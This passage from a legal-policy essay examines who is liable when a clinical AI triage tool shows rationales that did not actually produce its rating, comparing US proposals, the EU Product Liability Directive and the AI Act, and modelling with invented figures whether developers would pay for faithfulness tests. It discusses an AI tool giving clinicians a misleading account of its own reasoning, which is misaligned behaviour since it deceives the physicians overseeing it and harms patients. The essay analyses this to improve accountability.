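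No hospital, developer or patients' lawyer is known to have replied directly to the AMA's proposal, but hospitals and device makers have taken positions on related questions. In a letter quoted in an AMA resolution, the American Hospital Association asked the federal government for "post-development standards" to ensure the "ongoing integrity" of AI tools. Hospitals therefore agree with physicians that developers should do more, but they have little reason to welcome liability for every error of a tool they require clinicians to use.

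Device makers already oppose monitoring duties that apply regardless of a product's risk, and compulsory insurance would add to their costs. They could fairly object that insurers will struggle to set premiums when courts have decided almost no cases. Small developers might find the premiums hard to afford, but without insurance they are also the least able to pay an injured patient.

Patients' lawyers have the most obvious reason to worry. If a legislature protected physicians before changing the rules for suing developers, the man with chest pain would lose his most practical claim and still face every obstacle to suing the developer.

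The patient would be worst off if both American proposals became law. The RISE Act would protect the developer, the AMA's proposal would protect the physician, and the hospital would be liable only if it had been careless or had required the tool. If the tool was optional and the hospital had chosen it carefully, perhaps nobody would have to pay. A legislature considering either proposal should check whom the patient could still sue.

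### Other American measures

Some American lawmakers want to make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. The man would then not have to argue that software is a product, but he would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect contributed to the discharge. Congress is not known to have voted on the bill.

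California has enacted a narrower measure, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or blame someone else. The law would make little difference in the chest-pain case, where the developer would blame the physician rather than the AI.

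### Software under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024 to replace the one from 1985. It covers products first sold after 9 December 2026. It would therefore apply if an emergency clinician in Munich treated a patient in 2028 using a version of an AI tool first sold in 2027. A version sold earlier would be covered only if a later update changed it substantially.

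The definition of a product now includes software. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, whether they run on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer. If the developer is based outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The maker of a defective component, such as the language model inside the tool, can be liable too.

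Hospitals and physicians mostly remain under national negligence law. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if, for example, it builds a tool for its own use.

The preamble also gives the developer a possible defense by excluding pure information from the meaning of a product. The EU's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in the *Krone* case (2021), about an Austrian newspaper column on treating pain with grated horseradish. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

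The developer could argue that "normal ECG, normal blood test" is also just information, like advice in a newspaper. That argument seems weak, because the directive clearly treats software as a product and, unlike a newspaper, this software generated its words for one patient from that patient's medical record, as part of its function.

### Strict liability and the effect of warnings

As under strict liability in the United States, the man would have to prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale.

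Several of these factors help him. The heading above the displayed reasons is part of the presentation. Under the preamble, some misuse is foreseeable, including lapses of concentration when operating machinery, and a court could easily treat automation bias the same way. The developer's best response is that no tool catches every heart attack, so one missed case does not prove that this tool was unsafe.

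Disclosure alone would not protect the developer. According to the preamble, a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If a developer published that the displayed reasons fail 40% of the time, that would help it keep its immunity under the RISE Act, but a patient in Munich could use the same figure as evidence.

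Under the directive, the developer would remain fully liable to the patient for an injury caused by a defect, even if the physician's negligence contributed to it, though the developer could seek a contribution from the physician afterwards. The directive also bars contract terms that limit what the developer owes the patient. A licence that leaves final decisions to clinicians, as in *Sampson*, would therefore give the developer much less protection.

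### Disclosure orders and presumptions

The directive's rules on evidence address the patient's difficulty in seeing inside the tool. They work in stages:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the material in an understandable form.
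3. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective.
4. If the developer discloses it and the patient still faces excessive difficulty, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, causation or both. The patient must first show that what the court is to presume is likely.

The court also presumes a defect if the patient proves an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

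The man would start with a chart showing a low rating, two true reasons and a heart attack the same day. A judge might find that insufficient, since even good tools miss some heart attacks. A cardiologist's opinion and published research on unfaithful rationales would make the claim more plausible. The court could then order the developer to produce its validation results, complaints from other hospitals and the logs for his visit.

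If the developer had run deletion tests and withheld the results, the court would have to presume a defect. That presumption would not apply if the developer had never run the tests, because it would have had no results to withhold. The preamble extends disclosure to documents that a defendant can compile from existing evidence, but requiring a new experiment seems to go further. The most useful order would give the patient's expert supervised access to the preserved tool, so that the expert could delete the anxiety note and see the rating jump.

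The man might not need a presumption of defect if he gets that access. Otherwise, he might rely on the rule for technical complexity. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and under it a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The man must still show that a defect is likely, and a single wrong rating with plausible reasons may not be enough.

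This presumption could matter more in some countries than in others. In Ireland a claimant normally has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so a rule requiring a "likely" defect may add little. German courts usually require something close to full conviction, so the rule could decide a case there.

Causation is less certain. A missed heart attack is a typical result of a tool wrongly rating patients as low-risk, so the court could presume that the faulty rating caused the injury. That presumption is harder to apply to the displayed reasons alone, because their effect depended on what the physician was thinking. The developer could try to rebut the presumption with the physician's testimony that the two normal results justified the discharge without any software. As in Washington, the physician's account could decide the case, but in Munich the developer would have the burden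 of disproving causation.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer has a defense if no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. According to the preamble, this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the manufacturer knew. A developer could hardly use this defense for unfaithful rationales in general, since researchers have published simple methods for detecting them.

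The developer might argue more narrowly that nobody could have known that this tool gave so much weight to this old note, because the fault was rare and a reasonable sample would have missed it. An English case under the 1985 directive suggests that this argument would fail. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The judge refused the defense because the risk of infection was already known. By analogy, a developer that knows its tool can display false reasons could not use the defense just because it was unable to predict which patients they would affect.

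Countries may depart from this defense within limits. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and the new one lets countries keep such rules. A developer selling across Europe may therefore have the defense in some countries but not others.

### Delays and a withdrawn proposal

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, patients there would have to rely on the old national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

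The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims over AI easier, partly by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The man with chest pain probably loses very little from the withdrawal. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human decided what to do. The drafters reasoned that such harm was easy to trace to a human act, so AI made causation no harder to prove. The anxiety note shows why that reasoning is weak. A court can easily see that the physician sent the man home, but not why the advice was wrong or how the false reasons affected the decision.

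### The AI Act's duties on transparency and oversight

The EU's AI Act could help a patient indirectly, because it sets mandatory safety rules, and breaking one can trigger the presumption of defect. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias.

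A tool that displays false reasons arguably breaches both articles, since a physician can't interpret a rating correctly from reasons that did not produce it. This argument is stronger than the equivalent one under the FDA's exemption, because the AI Act requires regulated tools to let clinicians review the reasons, while the FDA makes that ability a condition for exempting a tool from regulation. But neither article prescribes a test for whether the displayed reasons actually produced the rating.

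In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) worry that Article 14 could also push liability onto physicians. They imagine a clinic that buys a fast, accurate AI system, has physicians approve its suggestions, and gives them more patients because approval takes less time. The physicians would have little real control, yet they would be the obvious people to blame. Giorgetti and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term from earlier scholars that is much like Lawton's "liability sink".

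They think training and enough time to review each output might help. They are less confident about explanations, because an explanation that a second algorithm produces afterwards only approximates the original system and may mislead. This is a good reason to interpret Article 14 as requiring more than a list of reasons on the screen.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the AI Act lists, including emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. The chest-pain tool could fit either description, so the developer might dispute which date applies to a patient hurt in early 2028. Someone hurt in mid-2027 could not use either article to establish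 a breach, although EU medical device rules already prohibit misleading claims about a device's performance.

### Immunity for publishing and presumptions for withholding

The RISE Act rewards a developer for publishing documents before anyone is hurt. The EU directive penalises a developer for withholding evidence after a patient has sued. Their effects depend on what the developer knew and did about its displayed reasons:

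| What the developer did | Under the RISE Act | Under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the reasons and published an ordinary model card | Probably immune, unless failing to test was reckless | No test results to withhold, so the patient needs other evidence or another presumption |
| Found a 40% failure rate and published it | Immune if it meets the other conditions | Can still be liable, and the figure may help the patient |
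| Found a 40% failure rate and concealed it | May lose immunity, and may face a fraud claim | Must disclose it if the court orders, or the court presumes a defect |
| Published nothing | No immunity, so ordinary state law applies | No penalty under the directive until a patient sues |

The RISE Act and the EU directive treat a developer that discovers the problem very differently, as the second row shows. The RISE Act lets the developer keep selling the flawed explanations and leaves the physician to cope with them. That would be defensible if physicians could act usefully on a 40% failure rate, such as by ignoring the displayed reasons, but it is harder to defend when the developer could simply remove those reasons. The EU directive keeps the developer liable until it fixes the product, but a developer that expects to hand its test results to an opponent may be reluctant to produce any.

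Neither approach handles the first row well. A law could close that gap by making immunity conditional on a faithfulness test, or by presuming a defect when a developer sells explanations it has never tested. The second rule would be harsh on developers until an agreed test existed.

The two approaches also give information to different people. A model card is public, so a hospital could read it before buying the chest-pain tool and decide to hide the tool's reasons. Evidence disclosed in a European lawsuit goes to one patient and a judge, and any trade secrets in it may have to stay confidential. The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but if the developer settles with the man in Munich, the next hospital may never learn about the anxiety note.

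## Who would pay to test whether explanations are faithful

A developer that has never tested whether its AI's explanations are faithful has no bad results to hand over to a patient's lawyer. Whether it tests anyway depends largely on what a test costs, how much compensation the test prevents and who would otherwise have paid it. There are no known published figures for clinical AI, so the calculation below uses invented ones.

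### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same AI tool, and its rationales are unfaithful. At each hospital:

1. Clinicians make 100,000 decisions a year with the tool's help. The advice is wrong in 2% of them, or 2,000.
2. Clinicians follow wrong advice 60% of the time when the rationale is unfaithful. They would follow it 40% of the time if the rationale were faithful. The unfaithful rationales therefore let through 400 more errors (1,200 instead of 800).
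3. Of those 400 errors, 5% cause a serious injury, which makes 20 injuries.
4. Each injury costs the patient $500,000, for a total loss of $10 million.
5. One injured patient in ten receives full compensation, so the defendants pay $1 million.

Across the 50 hospitals, patients lose $500 million a year and defendants pay $50 million of it.

A test costs the developer $2 million and reveals the fault. There is then a 60% chance that the developer repairs it, which prevents the extra injuries. Otherwise the developer knowingly leaves the fault in place, perhaps because a repair is too difficult or would put off buyers. The developer pays 10% of the compensation if it did not know about the fault and 25% if it did. Hospitals and clinicians pay the rest.

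The developer's gain from testing is what it would pay without a test, minus what it would expect to pay after one, minus the cost of the test:

gain = (share without a test × $50 million) − (0.4 × share after a test × $50 million) − $2 million

| Legal rule | Developer's cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge raises its share to 25% | $5 million | $2 million + 0.4 × $12.5 million = $7 million | Loses $2 million |
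| What it should have known counts too, so its share is 25% either way | $12.5 million | $2 million + 0.4 × $12.5 million = $7 million | Gains $5.5 million |
| A general warning cuts its share to 2% | $1 million | $2 million + 0.4 × $1 million = $2.4 million | Loses $1.4 million |
| Full immunity | Nothing | $2 million | Loses $2 million |

In the first row, a test gives the developer a 60% chance of avoiding a $5 million bill, which is worth $3 million, and a 40% chance of adding $7.5 million to that bill, which costs $3 million. These cancel out, so the developer's expected loss is the price of the test. In the second row, the developer no longer owes less for not knowing, so it has nothing to lose by testing.

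The test costs $2 million and prevents an expected $300 million of injury to patients, whichever liability rule applies. The developer has little reason to care because it pays at most $12.5 million of a $500 million loss, or 2.5%.

As written, the law on failure to warn resembles the second row, because it covers dangers a developer should have known about. But a lawyer can prove what a developer knew with one document, like the 2009 complaint in *Lowe*, while proving what it should have discovered takes experts and published research. Real cases therefore probably fall between the first two rows. The RISE Act would put a developer that published the required documents close to the last row. The EU directive is closer to the second row, because liability for a defect does not depend on what the manufacturer knew.

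### Which results survive other assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the developer's gain or loss from testing, in millions of dollars.

| Changed assumption | Actual knowledge only | Should have known | General warning | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | +5.5 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| One injury in 50 is compensated, not one in ten | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
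| Unfaithful rationales raise acceptance of wrong advice by 2 points, not 20 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| The chance of a repair is 30% | −5.8 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| A repair is certain | +3.0 | +10.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| The test costs $200,000 | −0.2 | +7.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Full immunity never gives the developer a reason to test, whatever the other figures are. The second rule always gives it a stronger reason to test than the first, because it raises the cost of not knowing whether explanations are faithful without raising the cost of knowing. It is much less certain that testing pays under the second rule, since it stops paying if fewer than about 2.7% of injuries lead to compensation or if the developer has fewer than 14 hospitals as customers.

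The most doubtful assumption is the 20-point difference in how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Under the second rule, testing pays for itself only if the difference is at least 5.3 points. Since explanations did not significantly change the harm in Jabbour's trial, the true difference could be close to zero.

The losses in the first column depend on how easily the developer can repair the fault. If the chance of a repair is below 60%, liability for actual knowledge discourages testing even more than full immunity does. If it is above 76%, the developer gains financially from testing. A developer can nearly always hide the displayed reasons, so a low chance of repair mostly reflects a fear of losing sales. But hiding them may not prevent all the extra injuries, because clinicians could still trust the rating alone.

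Juries may also punish a company that knew of a danger and did nothing. If a developer that should have known of the fault still paid 25%, but one that knew paid 50%, the gain from testing under the second rule would shrink from $5.5 million to $500,000. Punishing concealment therefore weakens the incentive to test, although it gives a developer that has already found the fault a strong reason to fix it.

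Under the second rule, the example also assumes that the fault exists, which a developer can't know in advance. Testing is worth the money if the developer thinks the chance of a fault is above about 27%. Given the results from Bolla and colleagues, a company selling reasons written by a language model should probably put the chance higher. Model updates are a bigger problem. A developer that replaced its model every three months and ran the full $2 million test each time would spend $8 million a year and lose $500,000.

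### How many injured patients receive compensation

Older research suggests that the assumption that one injury in ten leads to compensation is generous. *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) linked 14,700 medical records from 1992 to malpractice claims and found that 97% of patients injured by negligence did not sue. An earlier review of 31,429 hospital patients in New York found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed claims, according to Shepherd (2014) in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*.

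Insurers and defendants settled 73% of claims over injuries caused by medical error, according to California Healthline's *About 40% of Malpractice Claims Groundless*, which reports on a study by Studdert, Gawande and colleagues (2006). If 3% of patients claim and 73% of those are paid, about 2.2% of patients are compensated. At that rate, testing would lose the developer money even under the second rule.

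But the example concerns serious injuries, and the Utah and Colorado patients who did not sue were more likely to have had only a minor disability, so one in ten is plausible among serious injuries. The trends over time are mixed. Paik, Black and Hyman found in *The Receding Tide of Medical Malpractice Litigation Part 1* that by 2012 malpractice payouts per physician were 48% below their 1992 level. More recently, the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company reported in *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising* that fewer physicians say they have been sued, but the size of claims has kept rising.

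Many patients can't find a malpractice lawyer. These lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and pay the costs of the case themselves. In Shepherd's national survey, more than three-quarters of the lawyers rejected over 90% of the cases they screened. Over half would not take a case they were almost sure to win unless they expected damages of at least $250,000, and most wanted at least $500,000 when winning was less certain.

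Each injury in the worked example is worth $500,000. A case about an unfaithful rationale is far from certain to succeed, and it needs a software expert as well as a medical one, so many lawyers would decline it or sue only the physician. If they sued only the physician, the developer would pay nothing unless the physician or hospital sought contribution from the developer.

In Utah and Colorado, the odds of not suing were about seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for younger patients. The estimate is imprecise because only 18 patients in the whole sample filed claims, but older people do lose less in earnings, so their claims are smaller. They are also the patients most likely to arrive with a heart attack. A developer guided only by expected lawsuits would have the least reason to test the tools that older patients depend on.

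### Test results as evidence against the company that ran them

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents before trial. This process, called discovery, would normally cover a developer's deletion tests and the emails about them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lists lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices, Ford cars and tobacco in which plaintiffs accused companies of not disclosing dangers.

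The current litigation against Meta over teenagers' use of social media shows, outside medicine, how internal research can become evidence. Tennessee alleges that Meta disregarded its own research on harm to teenagers (*Meta accused of disregarding teen harm research in landmark child safety trial*, The News International, 2026). *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that the company, because of its core metrics, had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default. That resembles the 40% outcome in the worked example, in which a company has the information and leaves the product unchanged.

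A developer's refusal to test its explanations can also become evidence against it. Recently unsealed documents indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. If jurors treat a refusal to investigate as badly as knowledge, the developer's position moves from the first row of the table towards the second. But jurors can see a refusal only if someone inside the company proposed the research, such as a deletion test, and left a record.

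Companies can sometimes keep tests out of discovery by running them through their lawyers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2026 case about hiring software, a federal magistrate judge in California shielded bias-testing data that the company had generated at its lawyers' direction (Favro, *AI Governance*). If the developer of the clinical tool could test in complete secrecy and still pay only 10% after finding the fault, its expected cost under the first rule would be $2 million for the test plus 0.4 × $5 million, or $4 million. That is $1 million less than it would pay without a test, so secrecy would make testing worthwhile.

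If a developer tests under legal privilege and doesn't fix the problems it finds, injured patients never see the results. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Courts have held that routine business testing does not become privileged just because a lawyer takes part, according to IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. A developer that wanted to show good results to hospitals or a jury would usually have to waive the privilege, and might then have to produce its bad results on the same subject.

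Some trial courts have gone further and protected companies' candid reviews of their own safety, reasoning that disclosure would discourage them. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* gives the example of an Amtrak committee's report on an accident at work. Other courts reject this privilege, so a developer can't count on it. A better-established rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 407, stops a patient from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. This reduces the legal risk of making repairs after an injury, but it doesn't generally protect the test report that led to them.

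A sensible compromise would protect a developer that tests, promptly discloses the result to hospitals and either repairs the fault or hides the reasons, but not one that keeps the result to itself. In the worked example, capping the developer's share at 10% after prompt disclosure would cost the developer the same as secrecy, and hospitals would have the information.

### Disclosure duties and the incentive to look

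*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports that Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as society would want. They pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the risk, so they benefit from any information that helps them prevent harm. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider the decision to become informed or only the care taken afterwards.

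That favours the second rule in the worked example over the first. But the result for strict liability assumes that whoever causes the harm pays for all of it. A developer that pays 2.5% of the harm will run only tests that are extremely cheap compared with the injuries they prevent.

Laws requiring developers to disclose what they know can discourage them from testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company reports good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or never tested, so it loses only some of its sales. If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests must publish whatever it finds, which makes testing riskier, so fewer companies do it.

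In their model, either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes fuller use of the information companies have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more. The same holds when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the two systems are equivalent because buyers expect full compensation and so don't care about the risk. But patients mostly receive no compensation, and money can't fully compensate them for brain damage or death anyway.

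Polinsky and Shavell point to a solution, which is to regulate the testing itself. American rules already require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider and mattress makers to test fire resistance against a flame for 30 minutes. A compulsory deletion test for AI tools that display reasons would be similar and would have a similar weakness. Just as the brake test doesn't cover heavier riders, a deletion test on a fixed set of records wouldn't reveal the anxiety note's influence if none of the records contained such a note.

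Insurance can also discourage testing. An insured developer that has never tested pays a premium based on average risk. If it tests and the insurer learns the result, the premium may rise or fall, so a cautious company may prefer not to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this risk can give the information a negative value for the company. They also note that policies commonly renew every year, so an insurer can raise the premium after many claims, which preserves some of the incentive to be careful.

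### Hospitals and clinicians

Hospitals have more money at stake than the developer. If the developer pays 10% of the compensation in the worked example, and the hospital pays the rest on behalf of its clinicians, each hospital pays $900,000 a year. A test with a 60% chance of leading to a repair would save each hospital an expected $540,000. That isn't enough for one hospital to justify spending $2 million on the test, but if all 50 hospitals shared the cost, each would pay $40,000 and gain an expected $500,000 after that expense. They would still gain if only one injury in 50 led to compensation.

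Each hospital would prefer the others to pay, because a test of a particular version of the tool is useful to every customer, including those that contributed nothing. A group purchasing organisation, which negotiates contracts for many hospitals, could solve this problem by adding the cost to its members' fees. A large hospital system could also solve it by paying for the test itself, since it would receive most of the benefit.

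A hospital could also run a smaller test on its own records for $100,000, which would be worth funding by itself if the test was as likely as the larger one to lead to a remedy. Knowing the results is also less risky for the hospital than for the developer in this example, because the hospital already pays most of the compensation. The hospital would still be unwise to test and then do nothing. An American hospital may be able to keep safety analyses confidential under a 2005 federal law if it prepares them for an organisation that collects such reports.

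But a hospital may lack the access it needs to run the test, and only the developer can change how the tool weighs an old note. A hospital with a generous indemnity or flat-rate insurance would also save much less than $540,000.

Clinicians can do even less. If 500 clinicians shared the hospital's $1 million bill equally, each would owe $2,000 a year, but in practice they would pay almost none of it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that physicians rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets. A physician may care more about avoiding the stress of a lawsuit and harm to a patient than about money, but still has no way to rerun the software.

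A physician can ask whether anyone has tested the displayed reasons, ask the hospital to hide them, and report ratings that seem odd. One physician's question is easy to ignore, so medical societies are better placed to insist on an answer. The patient is in the weakest position because he may not know that software rated him, and he has no contract with anyone who could run the test.

### Common enterprise liability

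Common enterprise liability would hold the companies behind a product jointly responsible for the harm. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed it in 2014 for driverless cars, where several companies' parts may have contributed to a crash and nobody can tell which company was at fault. The injured person could recover damages from the companies as a group without proving each one's role, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves.

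For a clinical AI tool, the group could include the developer, the company that supplied its language model and the hospital. No American court is known to have applied the idea to clinical AI. In the worked example, the group would pay the whole $50 million without a test. With a test, it would expect to pay $2 million plus 0.4 × $50 million, or $22 million, which saves $28 million. Even if only one injury in 50 led to compensation, the group would save $4 million.

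The calculation changes so much because no member can now save the group money by remaining ignorant. A member can only shift the bill to another, and the members can write contracts to prevent that. Hospitals would have a strong reason to require a deletion test from the developer, and the developer would have a reason to require one from its model supplier.

This has drawbacks. A hospital that chose a tool carefully could still pay for harm caused by a developer's secret shortcut, and if the developer went bankrupt, the hospital might have to pay the full amount. Small hospitals might be unable to negotiate a fair split of the costs, or might stop using helpful tools. Including individual clinicians would make them responsible for software they can't inspect and would do almost nothing to improve testing. A legislature should therefore leave them out and let ordinary malpractice law deal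 with their mistakes.

Common enterprise liability also wouldn't help patients who never suspect the software or can't find a lawyer.

### Purchasing and reputation

Hospitals could make testing profitable without any change in the law. Suppose each hospital pays the developer $400,000 a year for the tool, another invented figure. Winning or keeping five contracts would bring in $2 million a year, the price of the test. If most of that revenue is profit, a developer with full immunity would still test if it expected the results to win or keep a few more than five contracts.

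Buyers currently have trouble rewarding good explanations because they can't recognise them. Mansi and Riedl call AI a "credence good", meaning that buyers can't judge its quality before purchase and must either take it on trust or have someone evaluate it rigorously. Unfaithful reasons can easily look better than faithful ones in a sales demonstration, because a language model can cite whichever facts sound most convincing.

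Negligence and contract law already give hospitals some reason to prefer tools that display reasons for their advice. If those reasons help physicians catch wrong advice, a hospital could be careless to choose an equally accurate tool that doesn't show them, and a physician can hardly have a duty to follow advice that nobody can question. But as with the FDA exemption, developers benefit from displaying reasons whether or not those reasons are faithful.

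In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies that stay silent are protected by ambiguity. A buyer would reduce that ambiguity by asking a developer directly whether it has tested its explanations. The developer would then have to say that it has, admit that it hasn't, or refuse to answer. To be credible, a good result should come from an independent evaluator. Under the Pieces settlement, independent evaluation is one way to support an advertised metric.

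A reputation for honest explanations might win a developer customers, but publishing a 40% failure rate could lose them to a competitor with a worse product and no published figure. A Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The argument is self-serving, but a company does have reason to fear misinterpretation when it is the only one publishing. It would have less reason if a large group of buyers required the same test from every bidder.

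### Accuracy or faithfulness

A hospital or developer could instead spend the $2 million on making the advice more accurate. If the tool were never wrong, unfaithful reasons could not lead anyone to follow wrong advice. In the worked example, reducing wrong advice from 2% to 1.33% of decisions would prevent the same 400 errors as making the rationales faithful. If faithful rationales lowered acceptance of wrong advice by only 2 percentage points, reducing wrong advice to 1.93% would prevent as many errors as they would. Because the evidence on clinicians is weak, accuracy could well be the better investment for many tools.

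The worked example ignores the harm that faithful reasons might also do. The tool's advice is right in 98,000 decisions at each hospital. If faithful but odd-looking reasons led clinicians to reject 0.41% of that good advice, that would be about 400 rejections. If each one caused an error as serious as those prevented, the benefit would disappear. Any test of faithful reasons should therefore measure how clinicians respond to good advice as well as bad.

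The choice is harder when the tool with faithful reasons is less accurate, which may be true of a simple model that adds up weighted factors. On the example's figures, that tool could be wrong 3% of the time without clinicians accepting more errors than they would from a tool with unfaithful reasons that is wrong 2% of the time. If the rates at which clinicians accept errors from the two tools differed by only 2 points, the tool with faithful reasons could be wrong no more than 2.07% of the time. A hospital can't choose sensibly until someone measures how much the reasons affect its clinicians.

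A cheaper option is to display no reasons. Mansi and Riedl cite two legal scholars, Babic and Cohen, who call explanations generated after the fact "insincere by design". Without them, a developer would have no faithfulness to test and could spend its whole budget on accuracy. Physicians would lose whatever help the reasons gave them, but they would know that they had only a rating and the tool's error rate to go on.

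The conflict over money is smaller than it looks for a developer that keeps the explanations in its tool. A first check, like the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues, could cost a tiny fraction of $2 million. Most of the $2 million would go on realistic patient records, trials with clinicians and repeated testing after updates. It makes sense to run the cheap check on every tool and reserve the expensive work for tools that fail it or that guide dangerous decisions.

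Faithfulness tests can also improve accuracy. The chest-pain tool might perform well on average, and researchers studying its accuracy might count the man's heart attack as one of a few unavoidable misses. If a deletion test led an engineer to the anxiety note, the developer could correct the rating itself. That would help the next patient even if the physician never looked at the reasons.
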